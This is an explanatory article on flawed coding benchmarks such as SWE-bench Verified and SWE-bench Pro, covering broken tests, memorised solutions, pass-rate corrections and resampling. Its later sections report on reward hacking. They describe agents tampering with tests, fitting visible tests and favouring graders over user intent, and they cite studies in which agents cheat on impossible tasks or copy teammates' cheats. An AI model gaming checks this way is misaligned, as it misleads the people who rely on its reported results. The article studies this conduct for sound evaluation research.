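OpenAI gives an example of each from SWE-bench Verified. The first comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can add type hints, such as the `str` in `a: str = None`, which means that `a` is meant to hold text. A user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints and asked to see something like `a : String` in the diagram.

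The developer who made this change put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file for the change contains this line:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`. An agent could give the function another name, or add the same code to an existing function, and pyreverse would still draw the right diagram. But Python would stop with an error at the test file's import line because it couldn't find `get_annotation`. None of the tests in the file would run, including any unrelated to type hints, so the grader would reject the patch without checking any of the file's diagrams.

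The second example is about SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers *x* such that *x*<sup>*n*</sup> and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a* exactly, *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The issue gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, where both 0<sup>5</sup> and 17 × 17 leave no remainder when divided by 17. An agent can resolve the issue by adding a check for this case.

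The original pull request fixed three issues, but the task statement includes only this one. The pull request also made the function work when *p* is not prime. Its tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two. A careful agent might notice that the function can't handle such values of *p*, but it would have no reason to think that anyone had asked it to fix that.

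### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified largely to remove such tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls the result a "human-validated subset".

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently. If an engineer flagged a problem, another team checked it.

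The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI judged that these flaws made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had underspecified prompts, and 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The rate among the audited tasks doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, and a model is likely to have trouble with a task that has a hidden requirement. Some of the 362 tasks outside the audit may also have overly strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy, so the full share could be somewhat higher than 16%.

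Even 16% is a lot for a benchmark on which the leading models differ by a few points. If no agent could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time, and the slowdown would be weak evidence that models had stopped improving. But models were already passing some of these tasks, which raises the question of how.

### Passing from memory

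OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 passes are worth 6.2 percentage points.

One of OpenAI's examples is a Django task about web forms that let users edit existing records without creating new ones. The tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, a name the task statement doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and its public release notes describe the change.

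A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the projects, their fixes and the discussions of them are on the open internet. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, statement, reference solution and tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. GPT-5 could have given the answers away, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

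All three models had memorised some material. Given a one-line hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from code that an Astropy fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's statement and fix when given little more than the task's ID.

Contamination differs from the false passes of the previous section because the patch may be good. GPT-5.2's use of `edit_only` can meet the task statement as well as the tests. But the pass no longer supports the conclusion that the model could do equally well on a company's private code, whose release notes it was not trained on.

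Overly strict tests make it a bigger problem when agents remember the original fixes. A capable agent can pass fair tests without remembering the fix, but if a task has a hidden requirement, whether the agent passes may depend on memory. Suppose two agents can each write a correct solution to every task in a benchmark of 100, and 16 of the tasks have requirements that nobody could guess. An agent that remembers none of the original fixes scores 84%. An agent that remembers the fixes for half of those 16 tasks scores 92%, and a customer comparing the two would wrongly conclude that it is the better programmer.

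OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Its evidence clearly shows that models remembered some tasks and that this could help them pass. It is less clear how much of the gain came from memory, because a model can sometimes guess a parameter's name from the conventions of the surrounding code.

### SWE-bench Pro

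When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and seemed less contaminated. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too.

An automated filter looked at every task's statement, tests and recorded attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the statement from those a programmer could fill by following the project's conventions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and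 formed their own views before they consulted the automated analysis.

The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Both percentages treat the 445 tasks that passed the filter as sound. OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce implementation details that the statement doesn't specify.
- *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
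- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other faults mainly cause false failures. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken is therefore not the share of tasks on which good work fails. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. The engineers may have been better at noticing what a test leaves out, which takes some imagination.

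An agent can still pass a broken task. About 180 broken tasks remain if we exclude those the engineers labelled mainly as low-coverage. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 75.4%. The best score was 80.3%, so the agent that achieved it must have passed at least 36 of them. It could have done so by guessing well, following the project's conventions or remembering the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

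OpenAI attributes the faults to the benchmark's source material. Developers write issues and pull requests to collaborate, often over a long discussion, and have no reason to make the issue, code and tests fit together as a self-contained exercise. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

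Datacurve's DeepSWE is a benchmark of this kind. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Brand and Denain's analysis, notes that the tests for DeepSWE's 113 tasks check observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. A test like this for the Pylint task would run pyreverse and check the diagram, so the function's name wouldn't matter.

Datacurve compared the tests in its DeepSWE benchmark with those in SWE-bench Pro, using 30 random tasks from each. It ran ten model configurations three times on every task and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

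Datacurve has an interest in this result. Its figure for false passes is also hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that new tests refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE. The AI judge probably missed many errors that those tests exposed. If it missed errors as often in patches on SWE-bench Pro, some of the "correct" solutions that the tests rejected were wrong, and 24% is too high. Still, the difference between 24% and 1.1% is large, as one would expect from tests that ignore the implementation. DeepSWE seems to have eliminated most false failures but still allows many false passes.

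### Why the estimates differ

Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, a much lower figure than OpenAI's 59.4%. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions in mid-2025 had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. Applying this rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gives 10%.

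Most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a share of difficult tasks with a share of all tasks. For the whole benchmark, OpenAI's estimate is 16% and Brand and Denain's is 5% to 10%. Applying Brand and Denain's 35% rate to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives 48 flawed tasks, just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest of the gap arises because OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in 59% of the difficult tasks they examined, not 35%. OpenAI had more people review each task, and any one of them could raise a problem. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was right about every task. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, and they counted a task as invalid when the issue complained about negative hours and the tests also covered negative minutes, which many programmers would consider fair.

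METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a much lower figure. As part of a larger study, it had maintainers of three of the projects review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

OpenAI counted tasks on which correct work could fail, whereas METR counted issues on which correct work had failed. For example, an agent may misunderstand the Pylint issue and draw the wrong diagram, as well as miss the name `get_annotation`. The task is flawed, but that agent should fail anyway. In addition, the maintainers judged whether they would merge a patch, which is a higher bar than whether it does what the issue asks.

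The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. One success in 27 is 3.7%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 19%. METR's result is good evidence that unfair failures are a minority of failures on SWE-bench Verified, but the true rate could be several times higher than 3.7%.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to audit tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine fields, well beyond software. For each task, the agent read the statement, the reference answer and any available grading code. It then had to imagine giving only the statement to five competent people in the field and judge whether most of them would produce work that the tests accept.

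The agent reported major issues in 8,819 of the 34,285 tasks it audited (25.7%), and 161 of the 168 benchmarks had at least one such task. Like OpenAI's "broken", the label "major issue" covers both tests that accept wrong work and tests that reject good work. It also covers incorrect reference answers.

The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but more than 40% in medicine and in safety and alignment. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues link the high rates to complicated environments and grading schemes, which leave more room for unstated assumptions.

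People had already found many of these faults independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed repairs to their own tasks. In one task, the agent had to write a single file that works as a program in two languages. The test required the folder to contain only the source file, so an agent that left a compiled copy there would fail. In another, the task statement said that authentication for a server was already taken care of, but the grader tried to log in with a password, so an agent would fail if it believed the statement.

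The auditing agent found 14 of the 21 faults behind the maintainers' repairs when it had recordings of agents' attempts as well as the task files. It also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks without access to OpenAI's article. People checked 56 major issues that it had reported from the task files alone, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. The agent therefore misses real faults and reports some doubtful ones, so 25.7% is best taken as a rough figure.

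Reading the task files turned up major issues in only 21 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (4.2%), far below OpenAI's 16%, and in 85 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks (11.6%). Some faults are hard to see until an agent runs into them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited eight benchmarks both with and without recordings of agent runs, and adding the recordings raised the share of tasks found to have a major issue by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

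They also recalculated published scores without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, removing tasks with major issues raised the leading agent's score from 79.2% to 84.1%, and also removing those with minor issues raised it to 90.8%. After the larger removal, one agent in the new top 15 had risen eight places and another had fallen eight. The recalculated scores may be too high, because flagged tasks may also be harder for legitimate reasons, and removing hard tasks raises scores whether or not their tests are fair.

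Communications of the ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* notes that models do far worse on SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection of tasks from after the models' training, and takes this as a sign that contamination, or memory of the tasks, may have helped them on the original SWE-bench. Part of the drop may also come from worse tasks, since the auditing agent found major issues in 70 of the 200 SWE-bench-Live tasks it examined, or 35%.

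A smaller study, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), used AI models to audit ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming tasks. The benchmark's own authors confirmed 12 defects, including grading code that rejected correct solutions and specification errors that made tasks unsolvable.

### Publishing the audit with the score

Audits like these are of limited use if the people who rely on a score never see them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't learn that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training, or that some of the tests checked for requirements missing from the task statement.

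Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a benchmark score would also disclose how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what its makers did to limit leaks into training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would also report a separate score for that part. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its Expert-SWE benchmark without disclosing what the tasks were or how it had vetted them.

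AI companies already disclose a little of this. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's of Claude Opus 4.7 both mention signs of memorisation in notes to their SWE-bench scores. But readers can't correct the scores from these notes. Nor can they do so from OpenAI's two audits, because the company published its overall findings without identifying each task it had judged flawed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues released their labels for every task, so anyone can recalculate a score or dispute a label.

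The proposal has a drawback that Ganhotra's rule would have to address. Future models would learn the name `get_annotation` from a public list of the details that hidden tests require, just as GPT-5.2 learned about `edit_only` from the release notes. Publishing only the labels, or repairing the tasks before publishing the list, would avoid this. For a benchmark that companies still use, repair seems the better choice, because a model gains no advantage from remembering `get_annotation` if the test no longer requires it.

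## What a pass rate says about the share of tasks solved

False passes raise an agent's pass rate and false failures lower it. If we know how often each error occurs, we can calculate the share of tasks the agent solved from its pass rate.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of many tasks. Let *s* be its true solve rate, the share of attempts that do what the task statement says. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that pass, and *b* the false-failure rate, the share of right attempts that fail. The pass rate *p* counts the right attempts that pass and the wrong attempts that pass:

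*p* = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how many people have a disease when they can only count how many test positive. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The chance that a passing attempt is right is *s*(1 − *b*)/*p*.

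This example uses *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.05. The value of *b* is a guess, but *a* is close to what Wang and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. If 11.0% of the 877 passing patches they examined are wrong, those patches make up about 13% of all the wrong attempts by the three systems.

| Pass rate | True solve rate | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 30% |
| 60% | 56% | 89% |
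| 90% | 94% | 99% |

At a pass rate of 20%, about 62 of 1,000 attempts would be right and 938 would be wrong. About 59 of the right attempts and 141 of the wrong ones would pass. Most passing attempts would therefore be wrong, even though the suite rejects 85% of wrong attempts, because nearly all the attempts are wrong.

The suite is equally strict in all three rows, so a pass is weaker evidence when the tasks are hard or the agent is weak. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that if a test never rejects right answers and its false-pass rate stays fixed, a passing answer becomes less likely to be wrong as the model's ability rises.

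Agents solved far fewer tasks on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Verified, which explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks in the audit by Yao and colleagues. The audit's new tests refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE but only 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. If every failing attempt was wrong and every attempt that survived the audit was right, the official tests accepted about 27% of the wrong attempts on DeepSWE and about 24% on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so by this measure the three suites are about equally good at rejecting wrong work.

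A pass rate can also be too low, as in the last row of the table. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the two kinds of error cancel. They write about AI models that grade answers, but the same mathematics applies to tests. The errors cancel when the true solve rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 75% in this example. The pass rate is too high when the true solve rate is below that point and too low when it is above. The errors also shrink the gaps between agents, so two agents whose true solve rates differ by ten points would have pass rates only eight points apart.

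In practice, *a* and *b* are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of attempts judged by people, and give a confidence interval that accounts for the sample's limited size. Suppose reviewers judge 100 right and 100 wrong attempts and find 5 false failures and 15 false passes. For an agent with a 20% pass rate, the formula of Lee and colleagues would then give a 95% interval from zero to about 13% for the share of tasks solved, however many tasks the agent attempts. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-pass rate, so judging more wrong attempts would narrow the interval, while judging more right ones would barely change it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − *a* − *b* is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimates.

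### Retrying until something passes

A company with a test suite can run an agent on the same task repeatedly and keep the first attempt that passes, which researchers call resampling. This raised hopes that a cheap, weak model could match a strong one with enough tries.

Suppose the attempts are independent, and each has a chance *c* of being right and passing and a chance *f* of passing while wrong. In the earlier notation, *c* = *s*(1 − *b*) and *f* = (1 − *s*)*a*. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts passes is 1 − (1 − *c* − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which approaches 100% as *N* grows. The chance that the first pass is right stays at *c*/(*c* + *f*), however many tries it takes.

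The example here is a weak agent with *c* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.05. The last column shows how it would do if the tests had no false passes.

| Tries allowed | Something passes | The agent submits right work | The same, without false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 52% | 15% | 18% |
| 50 | 97% | 28% | 64% |
| 500 | 100% | 29% | 100% |

With fifty tries, the agent passes the checks on nearly all the tasks but solves only 28% of them. More tries can't raise that share above 2/7, or about 29%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds if the agent makes all its attempts and submits one of the passing ones at random. It also shows that false passes can lower the solve rate by at most *N* × *f*, so they do little harm when the number of tries is small.

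In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit for models that write code. They used the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another benchmark of short Python tasks, to accept or reject solutions. They then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which accepted solutions were right. For most models, they had at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

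The weaker a model was, the more often its passing solutions were wrong. Several models' passing solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's single tries. Those models could not match GPT-4o by retrying until a solution passed, even with unlimited computing power.

Stroebl and colleagues regard false failures as less of a problem because the agent can try again. This holds if there are no false passes, but if there are, false failures lower the ceiling too. If the tests in the example rejected half of the correct attempts they now accept, *c* would fall to 0.01 and the ceiling would fall from 29% to 17%. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, *c* is zero and any pass from retrying is false.

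False failures also reduce the share of tasks solved when there is no second try. Iyengar examined an AI model that screened an agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the patches that the screening model rated at least 50% likely to be right lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Stroebl and colleagues then accounted for the harm of false passes by giving one point for a right solution, subtracting points for a false pass, and giving zero if nothing passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. They treated computing as free, so the only reason to stop was the risk of accepting a wrong solution.

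In the simple model, there is no reason to stop after five tries, because each new passing attempt is as likely to be right as the last. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on HumanEval. In their example, 87% of the model's attempts are right on easy tasks, which are 58% of the benchmark, and 13% are right on hard tasks. The tests accept all of the right attempts and a quarter of the wrong ones.

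With these figures, a solution that passes on the first try is correct 84% of the time. If the first try fails, the task is probably hard, so a solution that passes on the second try is correct only 58% of the time. On the third try, this falls to 42%. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct solution does good, the model should stop after two tries. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many tries the model had.

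### Training with the same errors

When reinforcement learning uses passes and failures as rewards, a correct attempt earns the reward with probability 1 − *b* and an incorrect one with probability *a*. The difference is again 1 − *a* − *b*, and it measures how strongly the reward favours correct attempts.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse training that compares several attempts at the same task. In their model, accuracy rises if 1 − *a* − *b* is positive, drifts if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. They found the same pattern when they trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Their theory predicts that reward errors slow learning but don't lower final accuracy, as long as 1 − *a* − *b* is positive. In the running example it is 0.8, so training should still raise accuracy.

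This theory treats errors as random, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. To see whether that matters, Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026). One set of copies earned rewards from the weak original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred extra tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two sets differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks.

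That is reassuring, but the models were small and trained for only 400 steps. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a model can learn to trigger may stop or ruin its progress, even if they are rare at first.

### Where the formulas break down

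The values of *a* and *b* depend on the agent as well as the test suite. Claude 2 passed 1.96% of SWE-bench's tasks in 2023. With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.05, the formula would give it a true solve rate of minus 16%. The tests must have accepted less than 2% of Claude 2's wrong attempts, probably because most of them were too far from correct to pass any reasonable test.

Stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the share of wrong attempts that passed rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of passing attempts that were wrong, and found that it was higher for weaker models. Both findings can be true because a strong model makes so few mistakes that, even if more of them pass, they can still make up a smaller share of its passes.

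A comparison between agents can therefore mislead even when both take the same tests. Suppose two agents each pass 60% of the tasks, and the tests reject 5% of each agent's correct attempts (*b* = 0.05). If the tests accept 10% of one agent's wrong attempts and 30% of the other's, the true solve rates are 59% and 46%. Error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another, though researchers sometimes have to assume they do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct an AI model's judgements of whether two reviewers had made similar points. The error rates came from a sample built around AI reviews, and the paper calls their use for pairs of human reviewers "a plausible but untested assumption".

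Retrying also helps less when some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten tries would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates that the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much adding a second model helps. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted systems all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues.

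Even on a single task, attempts may not be independent. A model may write nearly the same wrong solution several times, and an agent that reads the test results before trying again changes its work to suit the tests.

Checks can also miss the same mistakes, so adding more helps only if the new ones catch different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight AI judges on 500 MATH problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

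A pass rate depends on the solve rate and on how often the grader accepts wrong attempts and rejects right ones. It can't determine all three numbers alone, so someone or something also has to decide which attempts are right. Similarly, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the rewards and other signals available during training are not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers that the grader accepts. Correcting these errors requires separate audits of correctness.

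These audits also contain errors. Stroebl and colleagues had to exclude 28 MBPP tasks because every solution that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in how the larger suite compared large numbers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that an audit of a coding benchmark found 28 grading defects, of which 24 caused false failures and 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, the benchmark's makers had at first blamed the model. They recommend checking the benchmark whenever several separately written solutions agree with one another but not with the expected answer.

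Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones, and found that only 48% of these programs were verifiably wrong. If half of the false passes in the running example were actually correct, *a* would be about 0.08 instead of 0.15, and the estimated solve rate of an agent that passes 20% of its tasks would rise from 6% to about 14%.

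## What happens when agents work towards the test

A test suite's error rates are measured on a particular sample of work. Applying them to a new agent relies on the second premise, that the tests stay as reliable when the agent is trying to pass them. This premise can fail during a task, if the agent can run the tests and revise its work until they pass, or before the task begins, if training has rewarded the model for passing similar tests.

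Suppose a company finds that its tests accept 15% of wrong attempts and reject 5% of right ones when agents can't see them. The company then lets a new agent run the tests while it works. The agent solves 60% of the tasks, and on half of the others it revises its work until it passes, though it is still wrong. Its pass rate is 77%. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated solve rate of 78%, far above the true 60%. The estimate is too high because the false-pass rate has risen from 15% to 50%, even though the tests are the same.

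*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a decline of this kind on 43 KernelBench tasks. Agents repeatedly revised a program for a graphics chip and saw how fast it ran in isolation. A hidden measurement showed whether the program also sped up the training of a whole model, which was its purpose. The visible score had improved without any real gain on 26.4% of the tasks after 10 revisions, and on 57.8% after 100.

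### Fitting, recalling and tampering

People use "cheating" and "reward hacking" for several behaviours that have different consequences.

*Fitting the visible tests* means shaping the work to the inputs and expected results the agent can see. The split_bill function that recognises the four test bills is a clear case of reward hacking. Milder cases are harder to classify. An agent may write a general function, run the tests and stop once they pass, leaving a bug that no test exposes. Human programmers often do this, and it is better described as an ordinary mistake.

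*Recalling a known answer* means reproducing a solution that already exists. If the model reproduces it from training, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, the fault lies with the benchmark, since a model can hardly avoid using what it learned in training. Looking up the solution during the task is reward hacking if the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can work it out itself. In a company, though, reusing a published fix is usually good practice.

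*Tampering with the check* means interfering with the tests or the grading program so that the result no longer depends on the work. This is always reward hacking, because nobody who sets a task would accept it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI does not assume that a model that cheats meant to deceive anyone. Some cases are still unclear. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes agents that wrote code to read the answers to a set of problems, although the task contained no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it might not be cheating.

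*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, treats all reward hacking as a special case of false passes. That is too broad, because a retrieved solution, like a remembered one, may meet every requirement in the task statement.

### Training on passes

Reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour led to a pass more likely, even if the work was wrong. Suppose a model solves a hard task correctly once in 100 attempts and passes the tests with wrong work five times. Five of the six rewards then go to wrong work. If those five attempts share a habit, such as writing code only for the visible examples, training strengthens the habit and the false-pass rate rises. Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors doesn't cover this case.

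Unfair tests can have a similar effect. If the tests require something the task statement omits, an agent that follows the statement gets no reward, while an agent that works out what the grader checks for is rewarded. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that training on such tasks could teach models to aim for the grader's criteria instead of following the instructions.

In the Qwen team's records of attempts on training tasks, the model resolved 60.0% of the tasks overall. Attempts in which it retrieved existing solution material succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for attempts in which it tampered with the tests. The team had already closed the most obvious leaks, so training would probably have encouraged retrieval more than tampering. These are correlations, however, and the model may have tampered mainly on tasks it was already failing.

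Comparisons of models at different stages of training provide further evidence. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on versions of o3. When what the user wanted conflicted with what the grader would reward, the model favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents multi-step tasks that contain shortcuts. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning raised the rate at which one model used these shortcuts from 0.6% to 13.9%.

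Reward hacking can also spread to new tasks. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training GPT-4.1 on nearly harmless examples raised its rate of reward hacking on other tasks from 28% to 78%. But this experiment taught the behaviour directly, and ordinary training may not produce it as easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce it through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with deliberate loopholes. This was harder than expected, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models tended not to carry the behaviour from one problem to another.

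Agents can also pick up the behaviour from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated, so rejecting bad work is not enough if other agents can still read it.

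### Tests that contradict the statement

Reward hacking is hard to count because someone usually has to read each attempt to tell a clever solution from an illegitimate one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests so that no correct work could pass.

Changing the expected result for a nine-dollar bill from [300, 300, 300] to [300, 300, 301] would do the same to the bill-splitting task. The task statement would still require the shares to add up to the total, so any function that passes the test would violate that requirement.

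Zhong and colleagues made such changes to 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected value changed and one with an added check that contradicted an existing one. On the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the reference solution failed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests but were told to leave them unchanged, to follow the task statement and to stop if the tests were wrong.

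GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed value. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference, since within the SWE-bench tasks, agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones.

These rates come from tasks where correct work cannot pass the tests, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on fair tasks. However, they show that an agent may follow the tests even when its instructions give priority to the task statement. Such conflicts also arise by accident, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found task statements that contradicted their tests.

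### Scores on visible and hidden tests

With fair tasks, researchers can let the agent work towards one set of tests and judge the result with another. Zhao and colleagues did this in SpecBench, whose 30 tasks range from a program that reads a simple data format to an entire operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For example, the visible tests for a database check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. The task statement covers both the visible and the hidden tests, and a reference solution passes them all.

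Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. Their results on the hidden tests varied widely, and the widest gaps between visible and hidden results were on the largest tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks also had large gaps.

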